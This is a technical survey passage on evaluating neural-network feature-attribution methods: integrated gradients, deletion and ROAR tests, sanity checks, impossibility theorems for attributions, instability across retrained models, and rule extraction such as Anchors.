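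Input tokens in Steerling-8B are attributed using integrated gradients (IG), with a mask token as the baseline. The model was trained to generate text by filling in masked tokens, so a mask represents missing information to it. Madsen and colleagues argue that this baseline keeps IG's path within what the model saw in training, but that is true only of the path's two ends. The method also doesn't guarantee that a token's attribution equals the effect of masking it.

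Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven standard benchmarks. Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B scored 48.2 and 49.3, while four other open models of similar size scored between 60.0 and 67.3. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 and the three strongest models in the comparison averaged between 51.7 and 55.4. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much training computation, so these gaps don't show how much interpretability alone lowers scores.

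A fairer test compared smaller models trained with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module reduces performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. The fitted loss fell slightly faster with the module as computation increased, but they attribute this to the module putting the smallest models at a disadvantage. It makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters, compared with 4% of Steerling-8B.

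## Testing whether an attribution is faithful to the model

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model does. Faithfulness is hard to check because there is usually no correct attribution to compare against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew which features mattered to the model would not need to estimate their importance. Researchers therefore change the input, the network or the training data and check whether the result matches what the attribution implies.

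A convincing heat map is weak evidence that an attribution is faithful to the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heat maps for an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector uses no network or training data, yet its output closely resembled some of the heat maps. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted may conclude that the network recognised the bird, even though the heat map might look much the same for an untrained network. This is partly due to the network's architecture. In a network with one layer of small filters, a pixel's gradient depends on which units around it are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges show up even when the weights are random.

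### Deletion and insertion curves

To plot a deletion curve, the tester replaces the input's features with a neutral value, such as black, in order of credit, highest first, and records the model's score after each replacement. If the features with the most credit are important to the model, the score falls quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For an insertion curve, the tester starts with an empty or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so a larger area is better. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced both tests in 2018.

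The result depends on the neutral value. Take a model of four pixels, with brightness from 0 for black to 1 for white:

F = 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.4(1 − x₃) + 0.1(1 − x₄)

The input (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 1. Integrated Gradients (IG) with a black baseline gives the pixels credits of 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0 (attribution A). With a white baseline it gives them 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.1 (attribution B). If pixels with equal credit keep their original order, the deletion order is 1, 2, 3, 4 for A and 3, 4, 1, 2 for B. The table shows the score before any deletion and after each one.

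| Replacement | Scores for A | Average | Scores for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.62 | 1, 1, 1, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.82 |
| White | 1, 1, 1, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.82 | 1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Grey | 1, 0.8, 0.75, 0.55, 0.5 | 0.72 | 1, 0.8, 0.75, 0.55, 0.5 | 0.72 |

Each attribution does better than the other when the test uses its own baseline, which is black for A and white for B. With grey they tie, and both do worse than the order 1, 3, 2, 4, which averages 0.69.

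A deletion score is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the usual baseline is random order. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) ran the deletion and insertion tests on a network that forecasts grocery sales, using 30 randomly chosen series of daily sales. Attribution order beat random order by an average of 0.22 on deletion and 0.27 on insertion, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. But the standard deviations were 0.24 and 0.44, so attribution order was probably no better than random order for some products, and a good average doesn't show that the explanation for a particular forecast is faithful.

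### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two related tests for text in 2020. Both start from a set R of selected words, such as the k words with the most credit:

- Comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x without R). Higher is better, because the prediction should suffer when the selected words are gone.
- Sufficiency = F(x) − F(R alone). Lower is better, because the selected words should support the prediction by themselves.

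In the toy question classifier, selecting only "many" from "how many townships" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.9, the best possible, even though "many" alone scores 0. The problem shows up in sufficiency, where lower is better, because it is 0.9 for "many" and 0 for "how" and "many" together. In a network where either word is enough, selecting one word gives a perfect sufficiency of 0, and the omission of the other shows up in comprehensiveness, which is also 0 but should be high.

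Those tests use only the choice of words. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also uses the size of the credits. It treats them as a forecast of how the score will change when the input changes by a random amount I:

Infidelity = E[(Σᵢ Iᵢaᵢ − (F(x) − F(x − I)))²]

Here aᵢ is the credit of feature i, E is the average over the random changes, and lower is better. For the toy classifier, I can delete one of the three words at random, or it can delete all three:

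| Credits for "how", "many", "townships" | One word deleted | All words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| IG: 0.36, 0.54, 0 | 0.140 | 0 |
| Shapley value: 0.45, 0.45, 0 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Drop when each word is deleted: 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

Completeness guarantees that attributions correctly predict how the output changes when every word is deleted, but not when a single word is. Yeh and colleagues showed that, for any given distribution of changes to the input, a least-squares formula gives the attribution with the lowest infidelity. The choice of distribution therefore determines which attribution scores best.

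### Inputs unlike the training data

In all these tests, the score may fall because the input has been damaged, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned about their own test. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case with a network that detects security flaws in program code. Deleting the 20% of words with the largest gradients lowered the score by 72.33%, and deleting the top 20% by IG lowered it by 72.39%, but deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88.13%.

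Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. Their image classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), builds on this:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
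2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A bigger drop means a better ranking, and a random ranking serves as the comparison.

The experiments covered 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image collections at five levels of removal, with five networks trained for each combination, or about 1,350 in total. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and IG did no better than random rankings. Far better results came from SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared attributions over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the attributions over those copies. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found much the same for IG on small photographs, where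 a retrained network kept its original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were removed.

The result for IG is weaker evidence against the method than it looks. Hooker and colleagues used a black baseline and only 25 steps, far fewer than Swain and Singhi found necessary on another ImageNet classifier. ROAR also can't distinguish a poor ranking from redundancy. If neighbouring pixels carry the same information, a retrained network loses no accuracy when the pixels the original network used are removed.

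A deeper problem is that ROAR measures what information the data contain, not what the original network used. Hooker and colleagues tested it on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label. When they removed the features ranked least important first, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began removing the four informative features. They took the early fall as an artifact. But all 16 features shared a source of noise, and a least-squares model can use the other twelve to subtract it. The original model probably relied on those twelve features, and retraining hid this.

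Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that an attribution containing less information about the model can get a better ROAR score. In a simplified version of their example, there are two features, and the label always equals the first. Suppose a faulty model relies on the second. A faithful attribution points to the second feature, but a model retrained without that feature still has perfect accuracy, so the attribution scores poorly. A map that always points to the first feature, whatever the model does, gets the best possible score, so ROAR ranks it above the attribution that would help someone debug the model.

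Blurring heat maps before running the test improved their ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring uses only the map and so can't add information about the network. The likely reason is that removing connected patches hides more than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing a random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. ROAD, a 2022 variant of the test, has the same bias.

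### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues required only that an attribution change when the network does. In one check, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new heat map with the original. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

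Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. The heat maps from the two failing methods barely changed however many layers had random weights, so they can't help anyone debug the weights.

IG and gradient × input gave mixed results, though Sarpong and Commey's table lists IG simply as passing. The signs of the credits became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the bird's outline remained visible. With a black baseline, a black background gets zero credit from any network. A heat map of absolute values therefore omits the signs, which are the part of the attribution that depends most clearly on the model.

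Passing the sanity checks is weak evidence that a map is faithful, since a map of random noise would pass too. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, some of the change in a map may come from added noise.

Failing the test is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the task. If a picture has one object on a plain background, a trained and an untrained network may both produce maps of that object. The paper's experiments used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures because it highlighted the right object and produced a visibly different map for an untrained network. Its original failure is therefore less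 general, but a user with ordinary photographs still can't tell which situation applies.

### Planting the answer

Such constructed pictures supply what ordinary data lack, a known answer. Bastings and colleagues did the same for text. They inserted words that gave away the label, confirmed that the trained model used them, and checked whether attributions ranked those words near the top. The confirmation matters, because a model can ignore a planted cue. Sarpong and Commey note that the planted cue must also resemble the fault that someone is looking for. A method that finds a single give-away word may miss a subtle bias in phrasing. (Experiments that plant faults to see whether people can find them ask a different question, about the users.)

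He et al. planted a trigger, a small pattern that makes the network output a chosen label, and saved copies of the network as it learned the trigger. Across these copies, they correlated the probability of the chosen label with the share of the trigger that the attribution placed among the top 10% of features. In one example the correlation was 0.979 for gradients and 0.607 for LIME. The altered inputs resemble the network's training data by design. Ordinary deletion tests had suggested that no method worked on complex data, but IG did well on tests of this kind. However, correlation ignores scale, so a method whose coverage of the trigger rose only from 1% to 5% could still get a nearly perfect result.

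### How far methods and tests disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the raw values of different methods were not comparable. The researchers turned these concerns into six measures, such as the share of top features that two methods have in common, and compared six methods on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. Some of the rank correlations were:

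| Data | Methods compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| News articles, by word | LIME with other methods | 0.4–0.6 |
| News articles, by word | KernelSHAP with other methods | 0.2–0.4 |
| Photographs, by region | LIME with KernelSHAP | 0.90 |
| Photographs, by pixel | IG with SmoothGrad | 0.001 |

On the tabular data, gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and IG agreed with gradient × input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Much of this disagreement is to be expected, because the first pair measures rates and the second measures contributions. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output, with the same features and baseline and with enough samples. Practitioners seem to have no such routine. In a second study, 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or no way of resolving the conflict.

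*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Greater agreement does not necessarily reduce error, because methods can agree and still be wrong, as Xie and Al-Moubayed found with sparse autoencoder features.

The tests disagree too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a model with four yes/no features and a score of 20 when all four are present. They compared three attributions, taking the top two features as the selected set:

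| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different attribution scores best on each test, and the one that scores best on infidelity scores worst on the other two. This proves that reversals can happen but doesn't show that they are common. But Tomsett and colleagues found in 2020 that popular tests of heat maps don't measure the same thing.

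Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an attribution to be "faithful" is incomplete without specifying what the attribution is supposed to show. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values divide the total faithfully, giving the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the applications. That notice is a poor guide to what the applicant should check, because correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

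### Changing the attribution but not the prediction

Ghorbani and colleagues, and later Dombrowski and colleagues, made tiny changes to images that left the prediction almost the same but rearranged the heat map. This is possible in a ReLU network because its output is continuous but its gradient jumps between linear pieces. Let F = x₁ + z(x₂), where z is a zigzag 0.001 high with slopes of 5 and −5. Moving x₂ by 0.0002 can flip its gradient from 5 to −5, but the score changes by at most 0.001. A fixed ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so the change in its gradient is bounded. Sarpong and Commey's claim that the change in the attribution can be made arbitrarily large therefore can't hold for the gradients of one such network.

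IG is steadier in this example, because the zigzag's slopes cancel along the path and x₂ never gets more than 0.001. It is not immune, as its credits for max(x₁, x₂) jump from one input to the other when their order changes. Max-sensitivity measures such instability as the largest change in the attribution over all inputs within a small distance r:

max ‖a(y) − a(x)‖, for all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Yeh and colleagues showed that smoothing an attribution over nearby inputs lowers its sensitivity to small input changes and, under certain conditions, doesn't worsen infidelity. Smoothing does little to protect against a dishonest model owner, who can change the model instead of the input. Slack and colleagues, for example, built discriminatory models that looked fair under LIME and SHAP.

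### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey trace most of these failures to choices that users never see, and their central claim is that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They propose that anyone who publishes an attribution should report ten things:

- about the question: the model and the exact output explained; what counts as a feature and how the heat map was processed; and the baseline
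- about the method: how it treats absent features; its path or sampling scheme; the axioms it satisfies and violates; and its steps, samples, random seeds and estimated error
- about the evidence: the result of a randomisation check; at least one test of faithfulness and one of stability; and the known failures that could apply.

The claim seems right, since every method in the tests above required choosing at least an output and features, and most also needed a baseline. The checklist makes results easier to reproduce, but people only have to state their choices, whereas Shanklin and colleagues want them to justify those choices for a particular use. It also covers too little of the tests' own assumptions. Sarpong and Commey's model report for IG gives an insertion score of 0.74 without naming the curve's starting image, although they warn that these curves depend on it.

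## What complete and linear attributions cannot tell a user

Even when an attribution comes with every item on that checklist, the user still has to interpret it. If a model refuses someone a loan and the attribution gives income positive credit, the applicant may well infer that a slightly higher income would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such inferences can be no better than guesses if the attribution method is complete and linear, as IG and SHAP are. The result holds for any moderately flexible class of models, including neural networks.

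### The user's question as a hypothesis test

The user sees the credits and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model near the input. For example, either raising income a little raises the score, or it doesn't. A test is any rule that turns the credits into a yes or a no, possibly with some randomness. Two numbers measure how good it is:

- Sensitivity is the lowest probability of a yes among all models in which raising the feature does raise the score.
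- Specificity is the lowest probability of a no among all models in which it doesn't.

A perfect test scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the credits and answers yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, and for any guesser of this kind the two add up to 1. The theorem states that every test based on complete and linear attributions satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

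So no way of interpreting the attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same bound applies when someone looking for a spurious feature wants to know whether small changes in that feature affect the score at all.

The theorem assumes a class of models rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. Linear models don't meet this condition, because their slope is the same everywhere, and a user can recover it by dividing a feature's credit by the feature's change from the baseline. The theorem also assumes that the question is local, meaning that the neighbourhood it concerns leaves out at least some of the inputs the method uses for comparison.

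### Two models with the same credit

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but get the same credits. Suppose two lenders score applicants by income alone, the baseline is an income of zero, and the applicant earns $40,000. Each score changes linearly between the incomes in the table.

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 |
| $30,000 | 0 | 1 |
| $40,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
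| $50,000 | 1 | 0 |

A raise would help this applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. But both models output 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the input, so completeness requires income to get a credit of 0.5 in both. The outputs match at the input because B climbs below $30,000, far from the applicant's income, while A stays flat there.

A test receives the same credit in both cases, so it returns yes with the same probability p. Model A limits its sensitivity to at most p, and model B limits its specificity to at most 1 − p, so their sum cannot exceed the bound of 1.

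Knowing the score as well as the credit doesn't help, because both models give the same score. The same construction works for a credit of any size, not just 0.5. SHAP compares the applicant with many reference applicants, so the models' average scores over those applicants have to match, and one can adjust the models at incomes far from the applicant's until they do. Two hidden units are enough for either model. With income x in units of $10,000, A is 0.5 × ReLU(x − 3) and B is ReLU(x)/3 − (5/6) × ReLU(x − 3).

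Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, provided that unused features get zero credit, as they do in IG and in SHAP with a baseline or independent draws. If a model adds up separate functions of income, age and debt, each feature then gets the credit it would get from its own function alone, so replacing A with B inside the sum leaves every credit unchanged. Without the zero-credit condition, a complete and linear method could reveal the slope by setting income's credit to the model's gradient with respect to income and giving age the rest of the total.

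### Why the gradient escapes

The gradient for income is 0.5 in model A and −0.5 in model B, so it distinguishes the two models. It can do this because it doesn't have to account for the whole difference from the baseline. In a saturated network, the gradient is zero even though the feature mattered. Zero is still correct as a measure of local sensitivity, because a slightly different feature value would not change the score.

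The gradient reliably shows whether raising a feature will raise the score only when the change is small. Suppose the slope at the input is 0.5 and changes by at most 1 for every unit the feature moves. Raising the feature by δ then raises the score by at least 0.5δ − δ²/2, which is positive as long as δ is below 1. For larger changes, the score could fall even though the slope at the input is positive. Without a limit on how fast the slope can change, the same is true of any fixed change, however small.

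*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes this limitation precise for tabular data. It starts with the set of functions that the user considers possible and that give the observed prediction. An explanation is informative if it narrows this set so that, on some random samples of inputs, the remaining functions can produce fewer combinations of predictions than before. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a function can have the reported slope at one input and bend immediately afterwards. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative when the possible functions have low slopes and curvature, and SHAP does when the trees have limited depth.

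### Beyond the worst case

Sensitivity and specificity are minimums over all models in the class, so one awkward pair of models is enough to establish the bound, which is therefore a worst case. Training might never produce anything like model B, and a lender who requires scores to rise with income can rule it out altogether. The work of Günther and colleagues supports this argument but also shows that the user needs some additional reason to believe the model is simple, which the attribution doesn't supply.

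The failures also occur outside contrived pairs. The credit can have the wrong sign even in a simple family of polynomials. Let F(x) = bx − ax², with baseline 0 and input 1, where a and b are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The credit is b − a and the slope at the input is b − 2a. The credit is positive and the slope negative whenever b lies between a and 2a, which happens with probability ¼. In these cases the curve has passed its peak but is still above its starting point.

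IG and SHAP can also mislead because, even in a linear model, the sign of a raw credit doesn't give the direction of the slope. If a score rises with income and the baseline is the average income, an applicant who earns less than average gets a negative credit for income, although earning more would raise the score. Dividing the credit by the feature's change from the baseline corrects this in a linear model, but it doesn't help with models A and B, where the change is the same in both.

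The other reply is that IG and SHAP only divide up the difference between this applicant's score and the baseline score. Income accounts for all of that difference in both models, so the credit of 0.5 is correct, and the mistake is to read it as a prediction of what a raise would do. This seems the right way to read the theorem, but it helps the applicant little, because they already know the outcome and want to change it.

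### Querying the model directly

Once the user has stated the question exactly, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering it by running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. They argue that this can outperform many more complex attribution methods. For the loan applicant, the procedure is simple:

1. Choose the feature and the range of changes that matter, such as raises of up to $10,000.
2. Run the model on the original input and on copies with different raises.
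3. Compare the scores.

Testing 20 raises takes 21 model runs and no gradients, so the procedure works even when a company offers its model only as a service. To estimate how often the score rises over a range of changes, the user can sample changes at random. By a standard inequality, 185 samples are enough to estimate the share of changes that raise the score to within 10 percentage points with at least 95% confidence, however many features the changes involve.

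A guarantee about every possible change takes much more work. The score could dip between two tested values unless something limits how fast it can change, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Twenty values for each of ten features give about ten trillion inputs. Direct querying is also a slow way to survey many features, since each one needs at least one run of its own. A user could use attributions to choose which features to query, but low credit would be a poor reason to skip a feature.

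Arora and colleagues take up the recommendation to optimise for the task itself. Their method ranks the components of a language model using scores learned by minimising a loss that the user chooses. They point out that the theorem doesn't apply to this method. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the ranking, and the scores don't have to add up to a particular total. This removes one obstacle, but experiments are still needed to establish whether the learned ranking is any good.

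### When equally accurate models disagree

Querying a model shows how that model behaves. Retraining can produce an equally accurate model that relies on different features, especially if two features carry nearly the same information. Suppose a model predicts ice cream sales from two thermometers that hang side by side. One training run may produce a model that uses the left thermometer, and the next a model that uses the right one. A correct attribution credits whichever thermometer the model uses.

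Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem. It concerns rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values over a dataset. A ranking can have three desirable properties:

- It is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
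- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.)

The premise, called the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a correlated group, one gets more credit in some model and the other gets more in another. If it holds, no ranking can be faithful to all the models, stable and complete at once. Suppose the two features are readings from a left and a right thermometer. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say left above right, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. But the right thermometer gets more credit in some model, and a ranking faithful to that model must put right above left, which is a contradiction.

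Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem by computer, and it is correct. (They wrongly describe the earlier theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but IG has both properties.) The theorem follows almost directly from its premise, so the main question is when that premise holds. One sufficient condition is symmetry, meaning that swapping the two thermometers leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Exchanging the two inputs of any model that favours the left thermometer then gives a model with the same expected error and swapped credits.

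Real features are rarely interchangeable, but some nearly are. In a dataset of breast tumour measurements, the largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 gradient-boosted tree models, their order by SHAP value flipped 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. High correlation alone doesn't make the order unstable, because the features must also be similarly important. The order of mean area and mean concave points, which have a correlation of 0.82, flipped only 2% of the time. A set of real loan records had three correlated pairs but no unstable ones.

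Neural networks were less stable than trees on the tumour data. The order of 87% of feature pairs flipped more than 10% of the time, compared with 37% for trees. Sampling error in the SHAP values explains little of this, since repeating the calculation on one fixed network made only 11% of pairs flip at all. The tree figure is somewhat inflated because each model had a different split of training and test data. With a fixed test set, it fell to 23%.

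Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 tree models on each of 77 public datasets and found at least one unstable correlated pair in 68% of them. Their introduction misdescribes this as the share of datasets in which the *most important* feature changes. They call the figure a conservative lower bound because 20 models often fail to detect an unstable pair. But the figure could also be too high. By their own calculation, a pair that flips 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of counting as unstable, so a dataset with dozens of such pairs could easily be counted by chance.

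The practical effect can still be large. In a simulated lending system with five correlated kinds of income, 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants got a different top reason for refusal depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

### Averaging over retrained models

The proposed remedy is to allow ties in the ranking. The method, DASH, trains M models with different random seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages these values across the models. If training favours neither thermometer, the two thermometers' averages approach the same value as M grows, and the report can list them as tied. For features that differ in importance, averaging makes the order more reliable because the variance of the average falls in proportion to 1/M.

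How many models this takes depends on how close the features are. If Δ is the average gap between two features' attributions and σ is the standard deviation of that gap from model to model, keeping wrong orders to 5% takes about

M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

models. On artificial data, 25 models reduced the flip rate within correlated groups to below 1%. For tumour perimeter and area, the rate was still 29.8% with 25 models. It then dropped to zero with 50, but Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models in total, so there was just one possible set of 50 and nothing for it to disagree with. Their formula asks for about 120.

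Averaging also changes what the attribution explains, from one model's behavior to what models trained in this way tend to rely on. This helps a scientist looking for important variables or a lender who wants reasons that still hold after retraining, but it can mislead someone debugging the model in use. If one network out of 25 relies heavily on a hospital's marker in X-rays and the others ignore it, the average shows a weak effect, even if the faulty network is the one the hospital runs. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues themselves recommend reporting that model's SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning about instability.

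## Rules derived from individual predictions

An attribution explains one prediction, but someone debugging a network usually wants to know how it treats many similar inputs. One approach is to look for a pattern in many attributions and write it down as a rule. Sundararajan and colleagues did this in 2017 with their question classifier. Rule-based systems already sorted questions by trigger phrases that people had written, such as "when" at the start of a question that asks for a date. The researchers wanted to find new triggers inside a trained network:

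1. Train a network on WikiTableQuestions, a collection of questions about tables, to predict the type of answer each question calls for.
2. For each question, use IG to divide the score of the predicted type among the words, with all-zero embeddings as the baseline.
3. Look for words that get high credit for the same answer type.
4. Write them as triggers, such as "IF the question contains 'how many', THEN the answer is a number".

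"How many" was already a common trigger for numeric answers, and "total number" was a new one. The third trigger was "charles", to which the yes/no prediction on "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?" was attributed.

Whether "charles" is a bad rule depends on how it is used. If the network responds to the name, the rule describes the network correctly and exposes a fault. But the paper also suggests using such rules in a new rule-based system, where this one would misclassify any question that asks when Charles did something.

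Besides fidelity, coverage and precision would show how well the triggers describe the network. Coverage is the share of questions that a rule applies to, and precision is the share of those questions on which the network gives the rule's answer. Sundararajan and colleagues reported none of the three. They printed nine example questions, four of them with numeric predictions. "How many" and "total number" account for three of those four, but nine hand-picked questions can't support an estimate. They also didn't report replacing "charles" with another name to see whether the prediction changed.

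### Credits can't tell AND from OR

The trigger "how many" assumes that the network needs both words, and credits alone can't establish this. Take two networks with inputs x₁ for "how" and x₂ for "many". The first, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), needs both words, and the second, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), needs only one:

| | AND network | OR network |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither word | 0 | 0 |
| Score with one word | 0 | 1 |
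| Score with both words | 1 | 1 |
| Credits when both words are present | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Rules for a score of 1 | IF "how" AND "many" | IF "how"; IF "many" |

The credits are equal for any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry preservation, as IG and the Shapley value do. Both networks' outputs rise from 0 to 1 and depend on the two words symmetrically, so each word must get half. For the same reason, if a network outputs 1 when at least k of ten words are present and 0 otherwise, each word gets a credit of 0.1 when all ten are present, whatever k is.

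Attributions for other inputs can distinguish the OR network from the AND network. If a question contains only "how", the word gets a credit of 1 in the OR network and 0 in the AND network. But someone who sees only the attribution for "how many" can't tell which network produced it. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that they had not addressed interactions between features or the network's logic.

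A single rule can also be incomplete. "IF 'how', THEN 1" is true of the OR network, but it doesn't show that "many" would have been enough too. A complete description needs both rules, and the number of rules can grow quickly. For example, describing a network that requires any five of ten words takes 252 rules.

### Phrases from an LSTM

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, built a classifier from word credits. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers called the cell state. At each word, it multiplies each number by a "forget gate" value between 0 and 1, then adds new information. The score for a class depends on the final state.

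The simplest method credits each word with the change in the state when the network read it. These changes add up to the final state, so the credits add up to the class's logit. But suppose the first word sets one number in the state to 0.8, and the second halves it and adds 0.1, which leaves 0.5. Ignoring a squashing function that the network applies afterwards, the credits are 0.8 and −0.3, so the second word appears to be evidence against the class even though it added 0.1. Murdoch and Szlam's better version credits each word with what remains of its contribution at the end, which is 0.4 for the first word and 0.1 for the second.

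They then looked for phrases of one to five words with consistently high credit. A phrase's score is its average contribution to one class divided by its average contribution to the other. The resulting classifier checks the phrases from highest score to lowest and returns the class of the first one that occurs in the text. For film questions, the phrases have a slot for the answer, as in "written by" followed by a name.

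The table shows how often the LSTM and three sets of rules gave the right answer:

| Task | LSTM | Rules from remaining contributions | Rules from state changes | Rules from gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 95.3% | 86.5% | 81.2% | 65.0% |
| Sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | 87.3% | 76.2% | 77.4% | 68.0% |
| Questions about films | 80.1% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 57.4% |

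The choice of attribution method matters, since gradients gave the least accurate rules on all three tasks. Murdoch and Szlam say that the rules approximate the LSTM's output, but they reported the rules' accuracy, not how often the rules agree with the LSTM.

The accuracies put limits on fidelity. On Yelp, the LSTM was wrong on 4.7% of reviews and the best rules on 13.5%. With only two labels, the LSTM and the rules disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, which must happen on 8.8% to 18.2% of reviews. Fidelity is therefore between 81.8% and 91.2%. For the film sentences, the same calculation gives a range of 63.5% to 88.9%, which is too wide to be of much use.

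Many of the errors came from ignoring the rest of the sentence, as in two reviews that the LSTM classified correctly. "Gets the job done" counts as praise, but one reviewer used it to describe "a sleepy afternoon rental". The other reviewer meant it kindly when calling a film a gorgeous, mind-blowing mess, although "mess" counts as criticism.

### Anchors

A better rule would come with evidence that the rest of the input rarely overturns it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, made this the definition. An anchor is a condition A that is true of the input x and keeps the model's prediction the same with high probability:

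P(f(z) = f(x) | A is true of z) ≥ τ

Here f is the model, z is a random variation of the input that satisfies A, and τ is the required precision, set to 0.95. For the review "This movie is not bad", the words "not" and "bad" form an anchor. The method keeps those two words, replaces others at random with similar words of the same part of speech, and checks that the prediction is still positive. It needs only the model's outputs.

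The toy question classifier, which answers "number" only if a question has both "how" and "many", shows how the search works. Suppose that of 100 questions, 24 contain both words, 14 only "how", 2 only "many" and 60 neither, and that "townships" appears in half of each group. For the question "how many townships", the possible rules include:

| Words in the condition | Questions covered | Network answers "number" | Coverage | Precision |
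|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 24 | 100% | 24% |
| townships | 50 | 12 | 50% | 24% |
| how | 38 | 24 | 38% | 63% |
| many | 26 | 24 | 26% | 92% |
| many, townships | 13 | 12 | 13% | 92% |
| how, many | 24 | 24 | 24% | 100% |

The search starts with the empty rule and tries adding each word. "Many" gives the highest precision, 92%, but this is below the threshold, so the search tries adding a second word. "How" raises precision to 100%, and the search returns "how" and "many". *MAnchors* (2025) describes the rule as gradually changing from a general explanation to a specific one.

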